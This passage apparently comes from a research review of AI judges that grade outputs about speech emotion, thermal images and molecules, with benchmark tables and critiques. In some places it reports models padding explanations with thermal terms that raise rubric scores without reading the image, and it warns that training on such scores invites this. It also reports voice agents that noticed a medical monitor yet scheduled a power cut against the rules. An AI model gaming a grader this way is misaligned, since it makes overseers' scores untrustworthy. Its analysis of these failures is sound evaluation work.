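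Two further tests separate failures to detect the emotion from failures to choose the reply. In the perception test, the judge labels the emotion of each user turn, choosing between two named emotions. In the response test, it reads a transcript with the correct emotions written in and picks a reply. Together with the pairwise verdict, this gives eight possible diagnoses. For recording A they are:

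| Labels every user turn correctly | Picks the seafood apology from the labelled text | Picks it from the recording | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reliable judgment |
| Yes | Yes | No | Has both skills but doesn't combine them |
| Yes | No | No | Can't tell which reply fits |
| No | Yes | No | Doesn't detect the emotion |
| No | No | No | Fails at every step |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right without detecting the emotion |
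| Yes | No | Yes | Right without knowing which reply fits |
| No | No | Yes | Right by accident |

Miller and colleagues call the second row a Potemkin failure.

The diagnoses are more useful as totals than as explanations of single items, because luck can produce any of them. On single-turn items, a judge that detected no emotion, guessed on both audio tests and always solved the text test would count as "reliable" 25% of the time, compared with 37% for GPT-4o. On multi-turn items, the perception test is very strict because a judge must label all five turns of a conversation correctly, even though one wrong label often wouldn't change its choice of reply. A judge that labels 89% of turns correctly would pass only about 56% of the time if its errors are independent.

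### Results on single sentences

These are the percentages of single-turn items the judge answered correctly when prompted to attend only to tone of voice. Guessing gives 50% in every column. In the last column, the judge first labelled the emotion, then chose a reply based on a transcript with that label added.

| Judge | Pairwise | Matching | Perception | Response, given the emotion | Two steps in sequence |
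|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 76.5 | 96.6 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 95.5 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 77.0 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 58.4 | 53.6 | 67.1 | 89.7 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4 | 54.9 | 57.7 | 96.0 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 92.6 | 56.1 |
| Voxtral Small | 53.2 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 56.9 |
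| Phi-4-Multimodal | 48.7 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 78.1 | 53.8 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 47.9 | 46.1 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1 | 54.1 | 57.4 | 84.7 | 52.6 |

No judge got much more than 65% of the pairwise items right, but the judges failed for different reasons. GPT-4o nearly always chose the right reply when the text stated the emotion, but was not much better than chance at detecting the emotion. DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open model, labelled 70.3% of the emotions correctly but did no better than guessing on the pairwise items. Its accuracy on them rose to 64.7% when it worked in two steps, so it had some of each skill but had failed to combine them.

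Working in two steps also helped the Gemini models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro improving by 18 points. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the perception test named the two possible emotions and a judge grading real conversations wouldn't have that information.

The Gemini models did much better at matching than at pairwise judging. (The 86.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is less certain than the others, because it covers only 93 of the 189 items.) Some gap is normal, because comparing two recordings is easier than classifying one. Suppose a judge forms a noisy impression of each recording, with independent, normally distributed errors, and has no general preference for either reply. If its pairwise accuracy is a, its matching accuracy should be

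Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(a))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Gemini 3 Pro, a pairwise accuracy of 65.3% predicts 71% on matching, but it scored 91.0%.

A general preference for one of the replies could explain the rest. If a judge always favours the warmer reply, it is right for one recording and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on pairwise items even if it detects the emotion. In matching, it must use both replies, so the preference cancels out. Miller and colleagues argue that the replies are balanced, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the two replies in a pair similar ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. But for relevance and naturalness, the median difference was one point on a five-point scale, which is easily large enough to allow such a preference. A failed pairwise item therefore shows that the voice didn't determine the verdict, but the judge may still have detected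 the emotion.

People found these items hard too. Seven students, given the same instruction to pay attention to tone, each judged 50 pairwise items and scored between 54% and 72%. One of the paper's authors judged a smaller sample of 25 and got them all right. The median score of the eight listeners was 63%, so Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as a typical listener.

The low human scores mean some labels are hard to recover by listening. Each label records the emotion the researchers requested from the speech synthesiser, which listeners may not hear. The replies could also have lowered the scores, since they were written to hint at the emotion without naming it. The students didn't take the perception and response tests separately, so the cause is unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion 82% of the time when choosing between two, so the recordings do carry a good deal of emotion.

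### Results on conversations

On the multi-turn items, people did far better than any judge. Four students and one author scored between 87.5% and 93.9%, with a median of 90%. The judges' results below are for a prompt which explained that the user's emotion changes at some point, and that the judge should consider when and why:

| Judge | Pairwise | Matching | Perception, per turn | Response, given the emotions |
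|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 65.8 | 88.0 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9 | 62.0 | 81.8 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.0 | 79.4 | 88.4 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.6 | 66.4 | 88.9 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 51.6 | 59.6 | 52.3 |

The other six models scored between 48% and 52% on the pairwise items.

The Gemini models have more trouble choosing the right reply here than detecting emotion. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the emotion correctly in 88.9% of user turns. But even when the transcript stated the correct emotion for every turn, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, and 53.4% when the prompt left out the explanation. It often failed to connect the change of mood with the event that caused it.

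The length of the conversation doesn't explain this either. In an earlier set of 500 items, the user's last turn was enough to determine the choice. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% with the whole conversation and 75.4% with only the last turn.

Some of the multi-turn labels are odd. In one item, the user turns angry just after the assistant has booked a train, and the reply labelled correct apologises for confusion over that booking. A person who has read the explanation can solve the item by picking the reply that mentions the event just before the change. A judge that selects for a sensible apology may have little basis for choosing between the replies. The human scores show that people can solve the items with the explanation, but not how well they would do without it.

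The explanation also had a large effect on the judges, raising Gemini 3 Flash's matching score from 53.6% to 79.4%, a bigger difference than between any two Gemini models on that test. Bamgbose and colleagues found that the prompt mattered for speech whose emotion clashed with its words. Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdicts correlated with the linguists' at 0.05 when it was asked about naturalness in general, and at 0.30 when it was asked only about emotion. Both figures are rough because the test had just 46 clips. A low score on one of these tests therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a better prompt may raise it.

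### Synthetic and real voices

Synthetic speech lets researchers change only the emotion, but a judge may respond differently to real voices. Miller and colleagues repeated the single-turn tests with recordings of human actors saying the same sentences. For every model, the shares of the eight diagnoses on real speech correlated with those on synthetic speech, with a Spearman correlation above 0.9.

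This is weaker support than it looks. The response test uses only text, so its results are the same for real and synthetic speech, which raises the correlation. Miller and colleagues also don't report accuracy for real speech, and they had switched to synthetic voices because the actors' emotions were often ambiguous. The multi-turn items have no real-speech version.

Researchers can avoid relying on the intended emotion by having listeners set the labels. *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis* (2026) does this for 1,043 pairs of clips, where both clips in a pair have the same transcript. All three voters agreed on 45% of the labels, and on the rest two agreed and one abstained.

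### Comparing one attribute at a time

Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, used natural speech from public collections. Their benchmark has 5,175 pairs of clips, and the judge decides which clip better fits an instruction, such as to whisper, to stress a given word or to sound elderly. It can also call a tie, except on speaking rate. Six people judged 50 pairs for each attribute. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

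| Attribute | Pairs | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-Audio-7B | GPT-4o Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | SpeechJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 1,440 | 85.7 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 32.6 |
| Rate | 375 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 76.0 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 48.0 |
| Emphasis | 860 | 85.7 | 49.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 36.7 | 32.9 |
| Age | 1,500 | 52.7 | 56.5 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 38.1 | 25.8 |
| Gender | 1,000 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 39.3 | 47.4 | 29.9 |
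| Average | | 79.2 | 61.5 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 33.8 |

The five judges were 32 points less accurate than people on average, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 17.7 points less accurate. Most of its shortfall comes from ties:

| Attribute | People, pairs with a winner | Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs with a winner | People, ties | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 86.0 | 79.0 | 85.3 | 18.0 |
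| Emphasis | 95.3 | 82.3 | 76.0 | 19.3 |
| Age | 66.7 | 77.5 | 38.7 | 35.5 |
| Gender | 86.0 | 84.9 | 75.3 | 43.4 |

With ties excluded and speaking rate included, Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 82.5% and people average 85.0%. The model rarely calls a tie, which gives it an advantage on pairs with a winner, but it must still detect the attribute to choose correctly. Its main weakness is that it picks a winner when both clips fit the instruction equally well, or when neither does. A developer could use it to identify which of two clearly different clips is the whisper, but it would be a poor choice for checking whether a new synthesiser is better than the old one.

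Jeon and colleagues compared pairs that share a transcript with pairs that don't. On style, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% with the same transcript and 36.6% with different ones, while people scored about 86% and 85%. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on the words when judging style.

Ties are another possible explanation. SpeechJudge-7B, a judge trained to compare naturalness, recognised only 1.7% of the style ties but scored 65.6% on style pairs with the same transcript. Most of those pairs must therefore have had a winner, so most of the ties must be among the pairs with different transcripts. The published percentages imply that about a quarter of the style pairs share a transcript. If all of these had a winner, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on about 74% of the pairs that had different transcripts and a winner. The effect of changing the words would then be about 10 points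 instead of 47.

The pattern reversed when the models judged emphasis. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 43.5% when the transcripts were the same and 56.4% when they differed. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the models miss small differences in stress within one sentence, although an uneven share of ties could contribute here too.

### Detecting an emotion and acting on it

Some judges do follow the voice when the question is about it. Park gave six judges pairs of clips with neutral words, one spoken angrily and one calmly. With the clips joined into one recording, Audio Flamingo 3 picked the angry clip in 95% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 92% and GPT-Audio in 54%.

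Text in the prompt can easily override what a judge detects in the audio. Gemini 3 Flash identified the emotion, out of eight options, in 47% of cases from recordings alone. Its accuracy fell to 10% when the prompt also contained a written description of the clip with a wrong emotion label. A wrong language label had no effect, because the model could identify the language perfectly from the sound. Labelling the emotion first and then judging from text, which helped in the tests by Miller and colleagues, is therefore risky when the labels are unreliable.

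Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, found that newer models can also detect a cue in the audio and then fail to act on it. Mangla tested voice agents that take actions, so applying the results to judges is an inference. In one of the 183 scenarios, a caller agrees to have their power disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four best systems all identified the monitor when asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none applied the hold that the rules require.

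Mangla estimates that perfect detection would raise these four systems' scores by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that perfect decisions would raise them by 0.28. Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly on 40% of emotional calls when its prompt didn't include the relevant rule, and on 83% when the prompt included both the rule and a description of the caller's voice. The equivalent for a judge would be a prompt that specifies which kind of reply suits each tone of voice.

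Mangla also counted how often a system took the right action on both versions of a call. A system that reads only the transcript, which is identical in both versions, scores zero on this measure, though it can score 50% when each version counts separately. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 35%.

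## Tests on thermal images

A judge that can't read a thermal image can only grade answers about it by how plausible they sound. *RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, March 2025) found that even the strongest of 19 models struggled with such images. Later tests had more mixed results.

### How well models read heat

*IF-Bench* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models on 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. Each model answered every question eight times, in two languages and with the four options in different orders. The best model, Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6, averaged 84.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.0%. The results table has no human score, so it's unclear how many of the errors come from ambiguous questions. Models did worst at counting objects and at describing where objects are relative to each other. The average was below 60% on both,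 and the best scores were about 70%.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 86.2%, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.8%.

These scores are weak evidence that the models can interpret heat, because only 129 of the 680 questions are about it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each infrared image with a machine-generated translation into an ordinary colour photo, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell only from 71.1% to 69.2%. Even on questions about the causes of heat patterns, it scored 88.6% with the infrared image and 77.8% without it. One of those questions is why several people have uniform heat signatures, which already describes what the image shows.

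Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *ThermEval*, tested temperature directly. Their benchmark has about 55,000 questions in seven tasks, which range from recognising a thermal image to estimating temperatures. For the harder tasks, they recorded 35 people with a camera that gives a temperature for every pixel, and added a colour scale to the pictures. These are some of the results:

| Task | Guessing | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen (235B) |
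|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a body part of two people (% correct) | 50 | 84 | 74 | 57 | 54 |
| Rank one person's body parts by temperature (% correct) | 17 | 54 | 61 | 63 | 34 |
| Temperature at a marked point (average error, °C) | | 2.73 | 1.86 | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Temperature of a body part (average error, °C) | | 2.04 | 1.47 | 2.32 | 2.20 |

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail at reasoning about temperature. That fits most of the 25 models they tested, but Gemini 3 Pro did better than people on three of these four tasks.

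A small temperature error doesn't prove that a model read the image, because skin temperatures vary little. If their standard deviation were 1.5 °C, a model that always answered with the mean would be off by only 1.2 °C on average. ChartGemma, a small model built to read charts, had an average error of 1.20 °C for people two feet from the camera, about the same as human annotators (1.23 °C). But it scored 46% when comparing two people, no better than guessing. Some models sometimes answered with a fixed value such as 37 °C. A judge that did this would accept a normal temperature for someone with a fever. Comparing two people is therefore a better test of whether a model reads the image, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 points below humans on it.

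### Newer models on thermal video

*Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (Hu and Chen, 2026) tested seven open models on 865 thermal clips of people performing 62 actions. Given 20 options per clip, Qwen3.6-27B identified the action correctly in 52.3% of clips, but in only 16.7% of those showing coughing, sneezing or yawning. Models often labelled staggering as walking. On longer scenes recorded with both thermal and ordinary cameras, all seven models identified people's actions better from the ordinary video.

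One of Hu and Chen's results is directly relevant to judging because a judge has to reject wrong answers. They removed the correct action from the list and told the models to choose "none of the listed actions" if nothing fitted. Qwen3.6-27B chose this option only 6.1% of the time. RoboBrain2.5 chose it 98.5% of the time, but it also rejected nearly every list that contained the correct action.

A prototype fall detector already uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge thermal video. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026), who work for the company that makes the device, tested the model on clips of only 32 by 24 pixels. Excluding falls from a bed, the model recognised 67% of 414 staged falls and raised no false alarms on 499 other clips, some of which showed people lying on the floor and getting up.

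Many of the misses came from an instruction in the prompt to treat a person who goes out of view as not having fallen. Removing that instruction raised the detection rate from 69% to 83% on clips of two people, which the developers had kept out of prompt development. The model attributed 34 misses to the person leaving the frame, but in 28 of them its explanation described a fall, so it had read the clip correctly and then followed the instruction. Newer versions did worse with the original prompt and the same two people. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 86% of falls, Gemini 3.7 Flash 80% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 69%.

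### Grading the answer and the explanation separately

Because a model can pick the right option for a bad reason, Huang and colleagues had 11 general-purpose models answer the *IF-Bench* questions and explain each answer. The models also had to list their evidence, with a target, an image region and a thermal cue for each item, and state how uncertain they were.

Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored each explanation on three points:

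- the thermal score τ, from 0 to 3, for using valid infrared evidence
- the evidence score ε, from 0 to 3, for naming a target, a region and a thermal cue
- the misuse flag h, which is 1 if the explanation uses colour, texture or another visible-light feature as evidence about heat

An explanation counts as grounded if ε is at least 2 and h is 0. If the question is about heat, τ must also be at least 2. An output that software can't parse fails automatically.

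Here is how the rule would apply to ten made-up answers:

| Answer | Correct? | About heat? | τ | ε | h | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 | 0 | No, τ is too low |
| 7 | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | 0 | No, ε is too low |
| 8 | Yes | No | 2 | 3 | 1 | No, it cites colour |
| 9 | No | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
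| 10 | No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No, τ and ε are too low |

Eight answers are correct, so accuracy is 0.8. Five are both correct and grounded, so adjusted accuracy is 0.5. The grounded share of correct answers is 5/8 = 0.625, and the hidden-failure rate is the remaining 0.375. Answer 9 does not affect the hidden-failure rate, but it shows that an explanation can pass while supporting a wrong answer.

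### What the 36.9% means

With only the infrared image as input, the 11 models had an average hidden-failure rate of 36.9%, but their rates varied widely. The five commercial models averaged about 10%, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, 4.3%. The six open models, which have 1 to 7 billion parameters, averaged about 60%. The overall average weights each model equally, although the stronger models gave more of the correct answers. If all the correct answers are pooled, 33% of them failed.

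The failure rate was highest for questions about the type of scene (49%) and lowest for the two kinds of question about heat (13% and 16%). Some of these failures are debatable. For example, a road's lanes and junctions are visible as shapes in an infrared image and are a good reason to call the road a highway, but an explanation that cites only shapes can lose points on ε because it includes no thermal cue. The 46% of failures that cited visible-light features such as colour are more serious, because an infrared image doesn't record the colours of objects.

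### Replacing the infrared image

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with four other inputs. The "translation" is again a machine-made colour version of the infrared image, and the "hint" is a short text about how infrared images work. These are averages over the 11 models:

| Input | Accuracy | Thermal score (0–3) | Grounded share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared only | 0.716 | 1.441 | 0.631 |
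| Translation only | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.661 |
| Infrared and hint | 0.714 | 1.515 | 0.663 |
| Infrared and translation | 0.731 | 1.344 | 0.663 |
| Infrared, translation and hint | 0.732 | 1.416 | 0.685 |

With only the colour translation of the thermal image as input, the thermal score fell by almost half, while accuracy hardly changed. Huang and colleagues describe this as an erosion of thermal grounding that accuracy does not reveal. But a model that stops citing heat when it is given a colour picture is describing its input accurately. The grounded share, their stricter measure, even rose slightly.

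Average accuracy across all the models was stable, but the five commercial models lost 4.5 points on average, while the six small ones gained about 1. The stronger models therefore seem to have used information in the infrared images that the translations lacked, and the small ones apparently did not.

More troublingly, the thermal score for GPT-5.5's explanations fell only to an average of 1.08 out of 3 when the model had no infrared image. Some explanations may have been sensible inferences, such as that a moving car's engine is warm. But the required format included a thermal cue, and a model can supply one without any thermal data.

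### What the judges received

The paper describes the two judges as scoring "each output" and doesn't list the image among their inputs. Taken literally, this means they graded only text and could not check whether a region described as bright was really bright.

The published figures complicate that reading, because they imply that the judges passed 67% of explanations for correct answers but only about 18% of those for wrong answers. Weaker models give more wrong answers and also write worse explanations, but that alone would lower the second figure only to about 53%. The judges may have had the image or the answer key after all, or the explanations of wrong answers may have been vaguer, but the description doesn't show which.

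GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded their own explanations. The procedure limits favouritism because it keeps a label for groundedness or misuse only when both judges agree. It can't remove a preference that both judges share, such as one for the fluent style of large commercial models.

Huang and colleagues compared the judges' consensus with human labels on 48 items. Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for thermal grounding, 0.80 for visible-cue misuse and 0.85 for groundedness. Agreement was high, but the sample was small, and the researchers call the check preliminary. If half the explanations were grounded, a kappa of 0.85 would mean agreement on about 44 of the 48, and the true agreement rate could be from about 80% to 97%.

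### Citing heat and reading it correctly

A person and a judge could easily agree that an explanation cites heat even if its claim is false. For example, "The pipe is cooler than the wall, because it appears darker" names a target and a thermal cue. But if the pipe is hot polished steel, which looks colder than it is, it may be hotter than the wall.

The judges probably passed some explanations that contained false claims about heat. On questions about which parts of an image are warmer, they passed about 11% of the explanations for wrong answers, and an explanation that supports the wrong region will normally contain such a claim. The share of explanations for correct answers that contain false claims is unknown, because a model can choose the right option and still misdescribe the image.

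*T-CLIP* (2026), a project to adapt an image encoder to thermal pictures, had five human experts score its captions for thermal accuracy and separately mark whether each caption invented visible-light details. A caption full of correct thermal vocabulary can still get a low accuracy score under this scheme.

### Feedback that rewrites explanations

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair weak explanations without retraining the models. Their method, Thermal-Grounded Feedback, has four steps:

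1. A judge scores the explanation.
2. Four prompts produce feedback on its thermal evidence, its description of where that evidence is, its use of visible-light features and its confidence.
3. The model rewrites the explanation but keeps its answer.
4. A selector scores the new version and keeps the best one so far.

Across four small models and 200 questions, the grounded share of correct answers rose from 87.5% to 93.9%. The share of outputs that software couldn't parse fell from 12.1% to 4.3%, which may account for part of the gain.

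The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers calculated these scores with the same fixed rubric that the feedback loop uses to choose between versions, and keeping the highest-scoring version nearly always raises the score. The rubric also seems lenient. With the same kinds of input, the two-judge consensus had passed at most 72% of any small model's correct answers, compared with the 87.5% that the rubric passed before any feedback.

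A separate comparison by a language model is better evidence. In 1,600 comparisons, the model rated the revised explanation's use of thermal evidence higher 32.0% of the time and the original's higher 13.3%. However, 93.3% of explanations kept the same pass or fail result, while 5.1% changed from fail to pass and 1.6% from pass to fail.

Some revisions mainly add appropriate terminology. In one example, a model estimating the number of people in a crowd first based its explanation on a label in the input that identified the image format. Its revised explanation said the estimate was "supported by the thermal uniformity observed", which has no bearing on the number of people. According to the description of the method, the model receives its old output and the feedback when it rewrites, but the description doesn't mention giving it the image again.

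Using such scores as a training reward would be riskier. A model could learn that phrases like "heat signature" and "thermal contrast" raise its score, and add them to every explanation without getting better at reading images. The hint had a mild version of this effect, raising the average thermal score from 1.441 to 1.515 while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

### Checking claims against measurements

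Evaluators can avoid rewarding a model merely for using the right words if they have data to check its claims against. Junca and Junca compared the times Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in its explanations with when people actually landed. In 276 of the 279 falls it recognised, the first time given in its explanation was within a second of the landing, which a model could hardly achieve through vocabulary alone.

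Temperatures allow a similar check on still images. *WildFireVQA* (Habibpour, Alipour Talemi and colleagues, 2026) uses drone images with a temperature for every pixel. Its software defines a hotspot as a connected area of at least five pixels at 200 °C or more, with a radius of at least 0.75 m on the ground. A program can therefore test a claim that a fire is burning in the top left of the picture. Most public thermal datasets contain only coloured pictures, as Shrivastava and colleagues note, so this check is often impossible.

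Temperature data doesn't settle every question either. *FlameVQA* (Habibpour, Spodnik and colleagues, 2026) combined answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro with temperature rules and compared the results with one trained annotator's answers to seven difficult questions. The two agreed 86.5% of the time on how much of the scene contained active hotspots, but only 36.1% on whether a fire was burning behind heavy smoke. The paper treats the annotator's answers as correct, although it acknowledges that the smoke question is ambiguous even for experienced people.

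## Tests on molecules, and programs that check answers

GPT-4o accepts molecules written as text, though Ko and colleagues used GPT-4o grading answers about molecules as their example of a judge grading something it can't take as input. How well a model can judge such answers depends on how much of the molecule's structure it can recover from the text, and newer models recover far more than GPT-4o did.

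### What a SMILES string conveys

The SMILES string for the painkiller paracetamol is `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`. Each letter is an atom, and lower-case letters are atoms in an aromatic ring. The equals sign is a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. The string omits the hydrogen atoms, which a reader can work out from the number of bonds each atom normally forms.

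The reader has to rebuild the molecule's graph from this line. The first O comes just before the N, but both atoms are bonded to the same carbon, not to each other. The two ring atoms marked 1 are bonded, although they are at opposite ends of the ring's part of the string. To find the distance from the nitrogen to the second oxygen, the reader counts one bond to the ring, three around it and one to the oxygen, for a total of five.

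One molecule also has many valid strings, because the writer can start from any atom. `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1` is paracetamol too. Chemistry software avoids this by following fixed rules that produce a single "canonical" string for each molecule. The symbols @ and @@ mark handedness relative to the order in which the neighbouring atoms appear, so the reader needs both the symbol and that order to tell left from right.

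The string doesn't give the molecule's shape in space. Parts of a molecule can rotate around single bonds, so the same atoms and bonds can take many shapes, called conformers. Some are more stable than others, which affects how the molecule behaves.

### How well general-purpose models read structures

Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, set 816 short-answer questions about organic molecules and allowed no outside tools. GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning phase, did far worse than o3-mini, which reasons first. These are percentages of correct answers:

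| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count the carbon atoms | 4 | 70–92, depending on reasoning effort |
| Count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms | 11 | 89 (high effort, canonical strings) |
| Match the atoms in two strings for the same molecule | 0 | 52 (high effort) |

Across all questions, the three reasoning models scored 50% to 57% at their highest settings, and the non-reasoning models scored 3% to 7%. On the shortest-path task, o3-mini did much worse when the strings weren't canonical, so it relied partly on familiar ways of writing a molecule.

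A judge that can't count atoms may still recognise some functional groups. The fragment `C(=O)N` nearly always indicates an amide, so a model can confirm that a molecule contains one without reconstructing the molecule's graph. GPT-4o, the judge in the Mol-LLaMA tests, could therefore have identified many functional groups correctly without being able to check their positions.

By 2026, reading simple connections was no longer the main difficulty for strong models. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) asked GPT-5 for the shortest path between two atoms in 2,919 molecules that PubChem had added after the model's release. With low reasoning effort and no tools, it was right 92.2% of the time from SMILES and 82.7% from systematic IUPAC names. With MolJSON, a new notation that lists every atom and bond, it reached 98.5%. GPT-5 was worse at writing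 molecules, especially as IUPAC names. It converted 92.3% of SMILES strings correctly to MolJSON but only 43.5% to IUPAC names.

An accuracy of 92.2% per question can still be too low for a judge. If an explanation makes five claims about structure and the judge's errors are independent, the judge reads all five correctly only 67% of the time. With MolJSON's 98.5% accuracy, that rises to 93%.

The best notation depends on what the judge is checking. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, tested 16 models with nine notations. Notations that list atoms and bonds were best for most structural tasks. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy at counting groups that can form hydrogen bonds was 0.98 with one such notation and 0.81 with SMILES. But all 16 models did best with IUPAC names when they had to pick the molecule that matched a written description,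 probably because the names contain the same words as the descriptions. A judge of molecular descriptions might therefore do better with both an IUPAC name and a list of bonds.

Some recent results are less encouraging. In *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro got the molecular formula right only 58% of the time from SMILES, compared with 90% from an explicit graph notation. Accuracy from SMILES fell as molecules got heavier. Miscounting a single atom makes a formula wrong, and *Back to Basics* (2026) also found that both general and chemistry-specific models were poor at counting atoms and bonds.

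The claim that general-purpose models can't perceive molecules was therefore nearly true of GPT-4o, but it is wrong for GPT-5 on small organic molecules. It is still partly true for large molecules, complicated ring systems and unusual strings.

### Reading molecules in three dimensions

Newer models can also extract some information from 3D coordinates. In *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models the atomic coordinates of 30 conformers for each of 27 molecules and asked them to rank the conformers by stability. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so guessing scores 0. They counted only pairs with a clear difference in energy.

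Most models from 2024 and early 2025 scored close to 0. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67, which means it put about 83% of pairs in the right order, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61, or about 80% of pairs. MMFF94, a much older physics-based method, scored 0.93, or over 96% of pairs.

The models' errors were systematic. Hydrogen bonds within a molecule usually make a conformer more stable, but in 90 pairs the conformer with more of them was less stable because the rest of the molecule was strained. GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72 on these pairs, which means it was right on only about one in seven. Its explanations, like those of other models, often mentioned the strain but gave it too little weight. Semakin and colleagues think the models learned to underweight strain from chemists' writing. If so, a judge could approve another model's wrong explanation because both make the same mistake, and a chemist relying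 on intuition might agree with them.

### Finding and fixing errors in descriptions

Besides reading a molecule's structure, a judge has to notice false claims in a description of it and know why they are false. *MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with flawed descriptions that GPT-4o and four other models wrote for 525 molecules. Chemistry experts marked 1,193 errors of six types, explained each one and wrote a correction. At least two experts checked each item.

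In the test's four stages, the model names the types of error in a description, finds the wrong passages, explains what is wrong with a marked passage and corrects it. The first column below gives the F1 score, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The second gives the share of wrong passages that the model located with at least 50% overlap. For the last two columns, GPT-4o decided whether the model's answer meant the same as the expert's.

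| Model | Name error types (F1) | Locate | Explain | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 21.6 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.6 | 31.6 | 20.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 35.4 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| o4-mini | 48.9 | 24.1 | 43.1 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 43.8 | 50.2 | 15.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.5 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

(The paper prints 53.5 as o4-mini's F1, but the recall and precision in the same row give 48.9.)

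Even the scores for naming errors are less impressive than they look. If a typical description contains errors of two different types, a model that always listed all six types would get an F1 of 50%, about the same as GPT-4o. Every description in the test contains at least one error, so the scores also don't measure how often a model would find fault with a correct one.

The error-location test has a similar weakness. The average wrong passage is 420 characters long and the average description is 652, so a model that marked the whole description would overlap with an average wrong passage by 64% and pass.

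The low scores for explaining and correcting errors can't result from failures at the earlier stages, because the model receives the passage that the experts marked. They may still be too low, because GPT-4o compared each answer with a single expert version and might not have counted a different but valid correction as a match. Even so, a judge that can't explain an error is a poor source of feedback for improving a model.

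GPT-4o was especially bad at detecting mistakes in counting and in numbering positions, with F1 scores of 12.7% and 7.9%. A program can check both kinds of mistake exactly. Functional groups, counts, handedness and positions account for 56% of the marked errors, and software could in principle catch most of these if someone first turned the sentences into precise claims. Wu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better.

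### Judges compared with chemists

Few studies compare a judge's verdicts about molecules with a chemist's. *Foundation Molecular Grammar* (Sun, Yuan et al., 2025) describes a system that uses GPT-4o to split molecules into meaningful parts and explain each step. Repeated runs split the same molecule differently, so a language model acts as judge, comparing two explanations and choosing the one that shows better understanding. To test the judge, a chemist chose between the same pairs of explanations. Both were supposed to decide from the explanations alone, but the judge's prompt template also includes the molecule's SMILES string.

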